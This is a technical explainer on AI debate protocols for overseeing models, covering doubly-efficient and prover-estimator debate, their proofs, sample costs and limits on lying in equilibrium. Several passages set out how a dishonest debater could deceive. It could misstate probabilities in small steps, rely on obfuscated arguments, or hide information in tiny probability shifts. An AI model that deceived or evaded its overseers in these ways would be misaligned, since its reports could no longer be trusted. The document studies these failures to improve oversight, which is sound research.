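Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate doubly-efficient debate with the example of laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma once cost the US government $38.4 million. Every passage matters, but nobody can afford to pay experts to read every long draft a model produces during training. With a protocol like this one, an expert would read the same small number of sentences per draft, however long the draft was.

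### When people disagree

So far the oracle has always returned the same answer to the same question, but people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also model human judgement as a random process, in which the oracle returns the answer of a person picked at random. If three quarters of people would say that a study is flawed, the oracle returns "flawed" with probability 3/4, so the output of the program M is random too. M outputs yes more than two thirds of the time for a question in L, and less than one third of the time for any other question.

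A written record no longer protects against a dishonest Alice. Suppose M is a plan for reviewing 1,000 studies, and people are evenly split on whether each one is good enough to include. Alice can include only the studies whose results suit her. Her choices are dishonest taken together, but Bob can't point to a single wrong entry, because half the population would agree with each decision.

The protocol for Theorem 6.2 removes those choices from Alice. At each step, the debaters do the following:

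1. Alice states the probability that the answer to this step is yes, given the record so far.
2. Each debater obtains a number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is at most Alice's stated probability, the answer to the step is yes, and otherwise it is no.
4. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate by objecting to Alice's probability.

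If Alice states 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.75, they add up to 1.37. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.37, which is below Alice's 0.75, so the answer is yes. The copies prevent either debater from seeing the other's number before choosing their own. If at least one number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is uniformly random too. An honest debater can therefore keep the coin fair without the opponent's help.

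If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts the disputed question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability. If the two are close enough, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the answer to the last step decides the debate, and the judge doesn't need to consult anyone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a plan to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find it flawed. Bob objects, so human raters judge the study. Alice's estimate is right if about three quarters of them find it flawed.

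### The Lipschitz condition

Alice can still cheat by slightly misstating the probability at every step, because Bob can only prove an error that is large enough to show up in a sample of human answers. Over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a large change in the final answer.

Theorem 6.2 therefore covers only programs that are not too sensitive to such errors. Let O be the true oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, on every question x,

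|P[M says yes using O] − P[M says yes using O′]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one oracle question).

Suppose M collects yes-or-no answers from 1,000 people and outputs one at random. If an error changes each person's probability of saying yes by 0.001, M's probability of outputting yes changes by at most 0.001, so K is about 1. Now suppose M outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. If everyone is certain to say no, the correct output is "even". If an error gives each person a 0.001 probability of saying yes, M outputs "odd" about 43 per cent of the time, so K is in the hundreds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is hardly meaningful to compute such a statistic when one respondent's mistake can reverse it.

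This restriction matters because K can be as large as a multiple of T, and the number of human answers the judge needs grows with K². Debate saves human judgement only if K is small compared with the square root of T. In the informal theorem on the conference slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a constant number of queries is enough for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve. The theorem in the paper guarantees this only when K does not grow with T.

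### Where 3/5 and 2/5 come from

The proof sets d to 150K, rounded up, and d determines how precise everyone has to be. If every probability that Alice states is within 1/d of the truth, M's final probability of outputting yes changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

An honest Bob estimates each probability for himself and objects if his estimate differs from Alice's by at least 1/(2d). The judge rules against Alice if the sample differs from her figure by at least 1/(4d). With K = 1, these thresholds are a third and a sixth of a percentage point. How the debate goes depends on the size of Alice's error:

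| Alice's error (K = 1) | Honest Bob | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 points | Almost always accepts | The error is too small to matter much |
| 0.25 to 0.5 points | May accept or object | If he objects, he wins over 98% of the time; if he accepts, the error is still below 1/d |
| 0.5 points or more | Almost always objects | He wins over 98% of the time |

In the middle row, Bob is protected whether his estimate falls above or below his threshold, so the proof still works if he cannot measure human opinion exactly.

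When the right answer is no, M outputs yes with probability less than 1/3. The proof adds 1/150 for the effect of small errors, 1/25 for the chance that Bob or the judge fails to catch a large one, and 1/50 for the chance that Bob objects to a harmless one. Together, these limit a dishonest Alice's chance of winning to at most 2/5.

When the right answer is yes, M outputs yes more than 2/3 of the time, and small errors lower an honest Alice's chance of winning by at most 1/150. She may also estimate some probability badly, or the judge may draw an unlucky sample after a baseless objection. Each happens with probability at most 1/50, so she wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63. The theorem's bound is 3/5, rounded down from this figure.

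Winning three debates in five is a small advantage, but repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable here too. At a rate of exactly 3/5, the majority verdict of about 130 debates is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Twenty million answers about one step

The judge in Theorem 6.2 makes a very large number of oracle queries, though the number doesn't depend on the length of the computation. After an objection, the judge takes r = 192 d² ln 100 samples of the disputed step. With K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 20 million. For the caffeine review, this would mean asking 20 million randomly chosen people whether one study is flawed. With K = 10, it would be about two billion.

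The figure of 20 million samples comes from putting K = 1 into constants that Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not optimise. They do not state it themselves, and it isn't a measurement of how many samples debate must use. Replacing their probability bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, reduces it to about 3.3 million. Much of the sampling is still unavoidable, because telling 75 per cent apart from 75.2 per cent takes a very large poll. At 20 million samples, the protocol saves human judgement only if the full procedure would have needed more judgements than that.

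The honest debaters need even more samples, because they must be right at every step. In the proof, each draws 192 d² ln(100T) samples per step. For a run of 1,024 steps, each debater draws about 50 million samples per step and 51 billion in all. These samples are the debaters' own predictions and involve no people. A model that could output accurate probabilities directly would not need them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check the result. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a version of the proof in Lean 4, a programming language that can verify every step of a mathematical argument. It covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not memory use or other running time. It also replaces the joint coin flips with an outside source of randomness and uses different constants. They advise anyone unsure which constants to trust to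 use those in the Lean version. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a post to other Lean users, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

### Solutions that the debaters propose

In the protocols so far, someone has already written the procedure M, but a developer will often want the model to come up with its own plan and defend it. In complexity theory, a *witness* is a proposed solution or proof that a verifier can check. Here a witness could be a plan for reviewing the caffeine studies, with a justification for each part, and M would be the instructions for checking the justifications and then carrying out the plan.

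The protocol needs only one extra move. Alice writes down a witness w, and the debaters then argue about what M outputs when it receives both x and w. Theorem 7.1 covers oracles that always give the same answer, and Theorem 7.2 covers noisy ones. The winning probabilities are the same as without a witness, and so are the costs. (Theorem 7.1 lists a debater time of order T, but its proof gives the T log T of Theorem 5.3.)

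If the right answer is no, nothing Alice writes can pass the check, so Bob only has to show that her witness fails. An honest Alice needs a valid witness when the answer is yes, and the theorems assume that she already has one. For example, she can show that a 2,048-bit number is composite by giving its factors. The theorems guarantee that she can win once she has the factors, but they don't help her find them. A true claim can therefore lose because nobody has found a good argument for it.

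These protocols also block the obfuscated argument about primes. To defend her false claim that x is prime under the 2023 rules, Alice would have to write out the check of every candidate factor up to the square root of x. For a 2,048-bit number, that is up to about 10³⁰⁸ candidates, too many to write out. Any shorter argument for the claim must contain a step that a person following M would reject, and Bob can find it by checking the steps one at a time, which takes about as long as her argument. To show that x is composite, he can have M run the Miller-Rabin test, which is short enough to write out in full.

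Once everything is written out, an efficient Bob can find any flaw that M would detect, so a flaw can stay hidden only if the debaters are arguing about a summary of something too large to write down.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Having to write out the full argument severely limits which claims the debaters can argue about, because each claim needs a polynomial-length argument that people could check in full, given enough time. A superhuman model might reach correct conclusions through fast computations that have no short explanation a person could follow, and it could not defend those conclusions in this kind of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether some intermediate model could keep the efficient winning strategy without requiring the full argument.

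The honest debater must also predict human judgement extremely well. Suppose M asks 10,000 questions with fixed answers, and each debater independently mispredicts each answer with probability 1 in 1,000. An honest Alice's record will contain about ten errors, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. An opponent who can spot one of them wins, even if her conclusion is correct. An honest Bob has a similar problem. If Alice lies in one entry, he will see about eleven suspicious entries, ten of which are his own mistakes. If he can't tell them apart, he has about a 1 in 11 chance of choosing the right one. In the proof for the noisy version, an honest Alice estimates every probability to within a twelfth of a percentage point when K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may credit AI systems with too much power here, and ask whether an approximately correct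 oracle would be enough for the debaters.

The theorems also define the right answer as whatever M outputs with human judgement, so if people are systematically wrong about some question, their mistake becomes part of the definition. The randomness in Theorem 6.2 handles disagreement between people, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most people share, because that mistake is the majority answer. The paper leaves open whether debate could tolerate an oracle that is wrong on a limited set of questions.

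The witness version is especially vulnerable to shared mistakes because Alice chooses the argument. Its soundness condition applies only if every w would fail the full human check. If a very capable model writes an argument for a false conclusion and people would approve every step, the conclusion counts as true under the definition, and Bob has no winning strategy even if he knows exactly what is wrong with the argument. The guarantee against unlimited opponents covers every way of defending a flawed argument, provided people can recognise the flaw once someone points it out.

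## From a winning honest strategy to honest equilibria

A developer who trains two debaters to win does not choose their strategies, so it isn't enough that a good honest strategy exists. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect their theorems to training by turning a debate protocol into a family of games, one for each question x. Alice argues for yes, Bob argues for no, and each may play any program. Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and Bob's is one minus that. (The payoffs add up to 1, but subtracting one half from each gives a zero-sum game with the same incentives.)

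Honest play therefore guarantees Alice at least c when the right answer is yes, and Bob at least 1 − s when it is no. The appendix gives this as a justification for the safety of self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go.

### Right verdicts and right answers

The verdict is reliable in every equilibrium of these games. If the right answer is yes and Alice wins with probability less than c, she can do better by switching to the honest strategy, so the two players' strategies are not an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, she wins with probability at most s when the right answer is no. In an approximate equilibrium, each bound loosens by at most alpha.

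The developer, though, wants a model that gives right answers, and in these games no player chooses an answer. Alice has to argue for yes even when the right answer is no. A trained model also uses the same weights in every game, and training rewards it for its average result across them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, first released in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026) defines a game that is closer to training. The developer draws a question at random, Alice announces yes or no, and then she defends her answer while Bob attacks it. Doubly-efficient debate also fits this format. If Alice announces no, the debaters argue about a copy of the procedure M with its output reversed. When Alice has to supply a witness, she needs one kind for yes and another for no.

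### A limit on lying

Neither paper gives a limit on how much lying can occur in an approximate equilibrium of doubly-efficient debate in this format, but one follows from c and s in a few lines.

Take any approximate equilibrium. Let g be the fraction of questions on which Alice announces a wrong answer, and let v be her average chance of winning those debates. Each debater has an alternative strategy that changes nothing on the other questions:

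- Alice can announce the right answer wherever she now lies, and defend it honestly. She then wins those debates with probability at least c, so her overall payoff rises by at least g(c − v).
- Bob can switch to the honest attack wherever Alice lies. She then wins those debates with probability at most s, so his overall payoff rises by at least g(v − s).

Neither gain can exceed alpha, because the pair is an approximate equilibrium. Adding the two makes v cancel:

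g(c − s) ≤ 2 alpha, and so g ≤ 2 alpha / (c − s).

One player therefore has a lot to gain by changing strategy, however often Alice's lies work. If they usually win, Bob can gain by attacking them properly, and if they usually lose, Alice can gain by giving them up.

Suppose alpha is 0.01. In the protocols where the honest side always wins, c is 1 and s is 0, so Alice lies on at most 2 per cent of questions. In the noisy protocol, c is 3/5 and s is 2/5, so the limit is 0.02 / 0.2, or 10 per cent. At that limit, she wins half the time when she lies. Telling the truth on those questions instead would raise her chance of winning them from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of exactly 0.01 over all questions. Bob could gain the same amount by attacking her lies properly.

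The same formula applies to the small game in which a challenged liar loses a point. Telling the truth guarantees A a payoff of 0, and a challenge limits a liar to −1, so the gap is 1. With an alpha of 0.05, A can then lie up to one time in ten, as before.

Both alternatives are splices, which keep the old strategy on some questions and use the honest one on others. If the gap between c and s is narrow, this matters a great deal. Suppose Bob is weak and Alice wins every debate in which she tells the truth. A strategy that is honest throughout guarantees her only 3/5 on those questions, so the theorem doesn't promise that she would gain by adopting it. Comparing only with wholly honest strategies gives the limit (1 − c + 2 alpha) / (1 − s), which for the noisy protocol is 70 per cent. (The corresponding theorem for prover-estimator debate does use wholly honest strategies, but in that protocol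 an honest prover's guaranteed payoff roughly matches the most that the estimator has to concede.)

### Repeating the debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. This works even if the dishonest debater adapts to earlier runs, because the honest debater wins each run with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, provided the honest debater and the judge use fresh randomness each time.

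The table gives the effect for the noisy protocol with alpha = 0.01. The last column uses the unoptimised constants with K = 1, on the assumption that every run ends with an objection about a human judgement.

| Debates per question | Honest side wins the majority at least | c − s | Most lying allowed | Human answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 10% | 20 million |
| 11 | 75% | 0.51 | 3.9% | 220 million |
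| 51 | 93% | 0.85 | 2.3% | 1 billion |
| 101 | 98% | 0.96 | 2.1% | 2 billion |

The debaters' work also grows in proportion to the number of runs. Most of the benefit comes from the early runs, and no number of runs can bring the limit below 2 alpha.

The developer has to reward the debaters for the majority verdict during training. Taking majorities only after training makes the verdicts more reliable but doesn't change how often Alice lies. In the pair discussed earlier, she lies on 10 per cent of questions and wins half of those debates. With 101 runs per question she still wins about half the majorities, but honest play would win 98 per cent of them. Switching to honesty would gain her 0.048 instead of 0.01, so the same pair is much further from equilibrium in the repeated game. Training has to remove that larger incentive before the 2.1 per cent limit applies.

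Deciding by a majority of runs is wrong for some protocols. In the one that Li and colleagues propose, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob picks one at random to pursue, with probabilities that he calculates from the structure of her argument. An honest Alice always wins, but Bob may have only a small chance of catching a lie. If he has a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim at each of three levels, he catches the lie in about 1 run in 64, so a lying Alice would almost always win the majority. Rejecting her answer if she loses even one run fixes this. An honest Alice is never rejected, while a liar has about a 0.9 per cent chance of winning all 300 runs if the debate is repeated that many times. With alpha at 0.01, a single run sets no limit on lying, whereas 300 runs, each needing at most one human answer, limit it to about 2 per cent.

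### The strategies that have to be available

The limit holds only if both debaters can play the honest strategies and the splices. In the 2023 game they can, because any program is allowed. In training, they are limited to strategies that models of a given size and design can carry out. A splice also takes more computation than either of its parts, because Alice has to work out both the right answer and what she would otherwise have said.

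If one of the debaters lacks an honest strategy on some questions, the same argument still applies to the rest. Suppose on 5 per cent of questions Alice knows no valid witness for the right answer, or Bob cannot run the check that would expose a lie. In the worst case she lies on all of them, so the limit rises by five percentage points, from 2 to 7 per cent in the protocols with c = 1 and s = 0.

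In the counting example from 2020, this problem affects every question. Alice always lies, yet alpha is only about 0.01, because Bob has no usable strategy for finding her error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a trained model is safe, therefore requires honesty to be the best response both in the idealised game and for debaters with realistic computational limits.

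Alpha is the most a player could gain against the current opponent by switching to any other available strategy. It doesn't measure how well the opponent is doing or how fast the models are improving. Suppose Alice lies on 30 per cent of questions, Bob never catches her, and both win rates have been flat for weeks. An honest Bob who always caught her would gain 0.3, so alpha is at least 0.3 even if training looks settled. A developer can look for such gains by freezing Alice and training a new Bob against her. Finding a gain of 0.1 shows that alpha is at least 0.1, but finding none doesn't show that alpha is small, because the search may have missed a better strategy.

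Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy may exist but be impossible to find. They agree that if both debaters know the judge's rule and play optimally, Alice always announces the truth, which is the case where alpha is zero. But in training, the debaters have to learn the rule from verdicts. The 2023 theorems assume that the honest debaters can already predict what a person would say.

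### Every equilibrium, or only one

The derivation doesn't depend on what the lies are, how Bob answers them, or how the two debaters came to play as they do. It therefore limits lying in *every* approximate equilibrium, while a theorem that an honest equilibrium exists covers only one. The small game where a debater loses nothing by lying has an honest equilibrium, but the formula correctly gives no limit on lying there, since c and s are both 0.

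If we know only that some equilibria are honest, we still need a reason to expect the debaters to reach one of them. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debate between people. Its model often has many equilibria at the same settings, and the main analysis assumes that an "epistemic planner" steers the debaters to the one that best serves the truth. That assumption is reasonable for studying what good rules of discussion could achieve, but a developer training two models has no such planner. When there is a gap between c and s, the developer doesn't need one, because any approximate equilibrium is good enough as long as alpha is small compared with the gap.

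How training could make alpha small is a separate problem. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) offers learning methods for games with too many strategies to list. Lechner and colleagues point out that, with such methods, only the average of play over time approaches an equilibrium, and that work on them assumes the equilibrium answer is correct. For doubly-efficient debate, c and s provide most of what is needed to justify that assumption, but they don't establish whether the final pair of models resembles the average.

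### Honest play without a forecast of the opponent

The equilibrium argument uses only part of the 2023 guarantee. It depends on whether Bob has a better reply to a fixed strategy of Alice's, so a reply designed for that strategy would be enough. Doubly-efficient debate gives Bob a more useful strategy, one he can choose before knowing anything about Alice. He only has to check her work against M, so he doesn't need to predict her tricks, and an honest Alice doesn't need to predict his.

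In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Bob can limit the probability that any false answer wins to at most s, even if Alice changes her strategy from one debate to the next. This guarantee doesn't require her to be in equilibrium or to be trying to win. By contrast, a reviewer who has learned where one coder tends to hide bugs has to start again when the coder's habits change.

An honest strategy that beats any opponent is not necessarily dominant, the term Li and colleagues use for honest play in their protocol. Strictly, a dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative against every opponent. A strategy that always wins meets this standard, but one that guarantees only a 3/5 chance of winning may not. Suppose that in the noisy protocol the right answer is yes, the true run of M outputs yes 70 per cent of the time, and Bob has stopped objecting. An honest Alice wins about 70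 per cent of debates, but she could win all of them by stating that the last answer is yes with probability 1. Against a careless opponent, then, she may be able to do better by cheating, even when she is defending a true answer.

This cheating would not count towards g, because her announced answer is right. The limit applies to answers and leaves the arguments for them largely unrestricted. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that Alice has this freedom even when Bob is watching. In the noisy protocol, she can convey information about something unrelated to the question by shifting the probabilities she states by amounts too small to change her chance of winning appreciably. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

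The judge's verdicts can also be much less reliable than Alice's answers. With c at 3/5 and alpha at 0.01, at least 90 per cent of her answers are right, yet the judge may reject about two in five of those. Training can still work with these verdicts, because true answers win more often on average than lies do against an honest Bob. But a developer who used a single verdict to decide whether to accept an answer would often reject a correct one.

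## 2025: prover-estimator debate and the answer to flaws nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate protects an honest Bob by making Alice write out an argument that a person could check in full. According to the blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such an argument can easily be too long for a model to produce.

*Recursive debate* avoids most of the writing. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, the debaters follow one of them, and she splits that one in turn, until a person can judge what is left. The prime-counting debate works this way, but so does the debate over the false proof of primality, where Bob knows there is a flaw and can't find it. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues released *prover-estimator debate*, a protocol that keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw.

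Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right. If she can't find the flaw either, she doesn't know which of his probabilities to challenge.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but whoever wrote it is unlikely to know where they are. A reviewer who has to name a faulty line may well name a sound one and lose the debate. Under the new rules, the reviewer can say that each part is probably fine but that it's unlikely all of them are.

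### The rules

The following rules come from the corrected version of July 2026. (The 2025 version let Bob make each estimate conditional on the earlier subclaims, and it scaled the rewards differently.)

The debate is about a yes-or-no question. Each claim splits into q subclaims, and there are d levels of splitting. A fixed rule, such as requiring all or most of the subclaims to be true, determines the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The number ρ (rho), which is at least 1, bounds how strongly errors in the subclaims' probabilities can change the parent claim and sets the size of the rewards.

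The debate opens as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no.
2. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
3. The protocol draws a yes or no at random, using Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρ^(d+1).

If Alice says yes and Bob says 90 per cent, she has a 90 per cent chance of getting this opening reward. "The right answer is yes" then becomes the current claim, and each round has six steps:

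1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low or too high, or says that it is about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a *joint distribution* for them, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false. With six subclaims, there are 64 combinations.
4. The protocol draws one combination from this distribution and works out what it implies for the current claim, counting 1 for true and 0 for false.
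5. If Alice bet "too low", she receives the round's stake multiplied by the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she bet "too high", she receives the negative of that amount. If she said "about right", she receives nothing.
6. She picks one subclaim as the next current claim. Bob's probability for it is the one that his joint distribution implies.

Bob loses whatever Alice receives. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 70 per cent, but his estimates for its subclaims imply only 40 per cent. If Alice bet "too high", she gains 0.3 times the stake on average. She has to bet before she sees the new estimates, so she can't wait for an inconsistency and then claim to have predicted it.

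These rounds test only whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. In the last round, a person judges the current claim, and their answer replaces the draw. If the claim refers to evidence, a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies it, so she can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate took.

The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 2 and three levels of splitting, the amounts are:

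| Stage | Most that Alice can win | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/16 | Bob's probability for the question |
| First round | 1/8 | Bob's estimates for the subclaims |
| Second round | 1/4 | Bob's estimates for the subclaims |
| Third round | 1/2 | Bob's estimates for the subclaims |
| Last round | 1 | A person |

The later stakes are larger so that an honest Alice can win back what a lying Bob took from her earlier. The debate stays short. With q = 6, Alice states only 18 of the 258 subclaims in the full tree below the question, and the person answers one question.

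### One false subclaim in six

Suppose Alice claims that a program with six modules is correct. An end-to-end test fails, so both debaters know there is a bug. Exactly one module is faulty, but neither debater can do better than guess which one. Suppose also that a person can check a single module directly.

Bob gives the whole program a zero chance of being correct, so the opening draw never matches Alice's yes and she misses the opening reward.

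Alice then claims, module by module, that all six are sound. Bob puts a probability of 1/6 on each of the six combinations in which exactly one module is faulty. All six combinations imply that the program is incorrect, which agrees with his earlier estimate of zero, so Alice earns nothing in this round whatever she bets. Bob can keep his estimates consistent because he is allowed to give a joint distribution over the modules. If he had to treat them as independent, each with a 5/6 chance of being sound, his estimates would imply a 33 per cent chance that all six are sound, and Alice could profit by betting that zero was too low.

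She now picks a module, which Bob says is sound with probability 5/6, and a person checks it. The stake is 1.

| Alice's bet | Module is sound (5 times in 6) | Module is faulty (1 time in 6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too low" | +1/6 | −5/6 | 0 |
| "Too high" | −1/6 | +5/6 | 0 |

Neither bet gains her anything on average. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe her guesses about the direction of Bob's errors as no better than a coin flip. This is true of her average winnings, but she can be right five times in six by always betting "too low", with each loss cancelling five wins.

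If the modules are too big for a person to check, Alice can split the one she picked into six functions. Bob gives a 5/6 chance that all six are sound and a 1/36 chance to each of the six cases where exactly one is faulty, which matches his earlier 5/6 chance that the module is sound. After four levels, he gives each remaining piece a 1/1,296 chance of being faulty. That was also Bob's chance of finding the bug under the older rules, where he had to guess correctly four times in a row. Under the new rules, a piece is usually sound, and his estimate is then off by only 1/1,296, so Alice wins very little by showing that it is sound.

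If Alice knows slightly more about where the bug is, she can profit for a while. For example, if she picks the faulty module one time in four, betting "too high" gains her 1/12 on average. Bob can remove this gain by running a copy of Alice to see which module she would pick. He gives that module a 1/4 chance of being faulty and each of the other five a 3/20 chance, which returns her average winnings to zero. The same method works if she planted the bug herself and always picks the faulty module.

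A commenter on the post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, for instance two copies of the same model. He wrote that results like this need "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant". If Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

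### Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth

To extend the example to every possible Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed a precise meaning for "good enough" probabilities. They adapted one from research on risk prediction. A hospital's software may give a patient a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years, but the patient either survives or doesn't, so nobody can check the figure for that patient. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the predictions to generate made-up outcomes for many patients and comparing these with the real outcomes. The predictions pass if every test in a chosen class gives nearly the same result on both.

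Suppose half the claims in a set are true and half are false, and no feasible computation can sort them better than chance. Assigning every claim a probability of 1/2 then passes all feasible tests, even though each claim is either true or false. Dwork and colleagues stress that predictions can pass these tests without being close to the truth.

In the debate proof, the outcomes are the true answers to Alice's subclaims, and the predictions are Bob's. A test is a short computation f that sees the claim, a combination of answers and Bob's joint distribution. It may also consult Alice's strategy, and it returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are *indistinguishable* from the truth, with tolerance δ, if for every such test

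|average of f on the true answers − average of f on answers drawn from Bob's distribution| < δ.

The averages are over the questions that the developer trains on and the claims that come up in debates about them.

Bob's task depends heavily on how much information the tests can use. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing the survival software. In a mild audit, the board sees only the prediction for each patient in front of it, and a predictor can pass with a circuit whose size grows in proportion to 1/δ². In the strictest audits, the board can also ask the software about patients outside the sample, or read its code. Once the board can ask about other patients, the predictor that Dwork and colleagues construct grows exponentially in 1/δ², and they give evidence that no efficient construction exists in general. The debate proof uses mild tests, which have access to Bob's estimates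 for the claim at hand but not for other claims.

### Building the estimator by gradient descent

The proof fixes Alice's strategy and constructs a Bob to face it. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If some test can tell his draws from the truth by at least δ, he corrects his probabilities:

- If the test scores higher on the truth than on his draws, he adds a small multiple of the test's score to the probability of each combination. If it scores lower, he subtracts it.
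- He then moves to the nearest set of numbers that are valid probabilities.

He repeats this until no test works.

Suppose 40 per cent of the subclaims are about library calls, Alice can recognise those, and 80 per cent of them are true. Bob starts at 50 per cent for everything. One test returns 1 for a library call with the answer "true", −1 for a library call with the answer "false", and 0 for anything else. It averages 0.24 on the true answers and 0 on answers drawn from Bob's estimates. If δ is 0.05, Bob only has to raise his estimate for library calls to just above 73.75 per cent to bring the gap below δ. He never learns which of these claims are false, but he doesn't need to if Alice can't tell either.

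The corrections can't go on for ever, because the procedure is a case of *online gradient descent*. An algorithm of this type makes a series of choices, incurs a loss after each one, and then moves in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a bound for the regret after T steps,

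regret ≤ (3/2) G D √T,

where D is the diameter of the set of possible choices and G limits how steep the losses can be. The bound holds even if each loss is completely unlike the ones before it.

In Bob's case, a choice is a full table of probabilities, and the loss is the gap that the current test detects. The truth itself would have had a loss of zero at every step, because no test can tell the truth from the truth. Bob's total loss is therefore no more than his regret, which grows only with the square root of T. But he makes a correction only when the gap is at least δ, so after T corrections his total loss is at least Tδ. With the values of G and D that apply here, both statements can be true only if

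T ≤ 9 × 2^q / δ².

After at most that many corrections, no test can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth. The limit depends on the number of subclaims per claim and the tolerance, but not on the length of the full argument or the number of strategies available to Alice.

The finished Bob is a circuit that starts from equal probabilities and applies the same corrections in the same order. Each correction requires about one evaluation of a test for every combination of answers, or 64 when q is 6, and each test consults Alice at most q times. As long as q is small, Bob is therefore a small circuit with gates that can call Alice's strategy. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) measures the complexity of predictors in the same relative way, by counting gates that call a given class of functions, and also obtains a number proportional to 1/δ². In the debate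 theorem, the size of Bob's circuit is of order q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question and η is the total error that the theorem allows. (The construction shows only that such a Bob exists, since nobody could make the corrections without already knowing the true answers.)

The proof builds Bob's strategy from the top of the debate down. Alice's strategy and Bob's earlier estimates determine which claims reach each round, and Bob's estimates for that round must then pass the tests on those claims.

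### Why Alice can't profit in any round

In any round where Bob estimates subclaims, let a be Alice's bet, counted as 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Let p be Bob's probability for the current claim, m the answer that the draw implies, and t the true answer. Alice receives the stake times a(m − p).

Her reward is simple enough to be one of the tests, so replacing Bob's draw with the true answers to the subclaims changes its average by less than δ. The true answers to the subclaims imply the true answer to the claim, because a valid splitting rule has to work that way. So m becomes t, and Alice's average reward is within δ of the average of

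stake × a(t − p).

This would be large if Alice could find a claim that Bob had badly misjudged and bet in the right direction. But in every round after the first, p comes from the joint distribution Bob gave one round earlier, which also passes every test. One test runs Alice to see which subclaim she picks and how she bets, then returns the stake times her bet times the answer to that subclaim. The average result is the average of stake × a × t when the test uses the true answers, and the average of stake × a × p when it uses answers drawn from Bob's distribution. These two averages differ by less than δ, so the average of stake × a(t − p) is also below δ. For the first round, the same argument applies to Bob's opening probability.

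Alice therefore gains less than 2δ on average in each of these rounds. In the last round, she gains less than δ on average, because a person supplies the answer and there is no draw to replace.

That leaves the opening reward, which is also a test. If the protocol drew from the truth instead of from Bob's probability, Alice would receive 1/ρ^(d+1) exactly when her answer was right. Her average opening reward is therefore at most P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + δ, where P(correct) is the fraction of questions she answers correctly.

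Adding up the opening, the d rounds with splits and the last round gives a total error of (2d + 2)δ. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues write 2d + 1, which seems to leave out the last round, but the difference affects only a constant in the size of Bob's circuit.) Setting δ to η/(2d + 2) gives the soundness half of their Theorem 6.1. For every strategy of Alice's, some Bob of the stated size ensures that

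Alice's average payoff ≤ P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

With ρ = 2 and d = 3, the first term is 1/16, or 0.0625, if Alice is always right, and 0.0375 if she is right on only 60 per cent of questions. With η = 0.005, her average payoff in the second case is at most 0.0425, however she argues. She can get about 0.0625 by answering and arguing honestly if her arguments meet the conditions in the theorem's other half, so lying on 40 per cent of questions lowers her average payoff by at least 0.02.

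The size of this gap matters for training. In ordinary recursive debate with six subclaims and three levels, a Bob who picks subclaims at random finds a single flaw in one debate out of 216. The gap in prover-estimator debate is of order 1/ρ^d, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that of the order of ρ^d debates are enough for a useful training signal. For arguments stable enough to allow ρ = 2, that is about eight. (Alice's winnings also vary by chance from one debate to the next, which would raise the number needed.)

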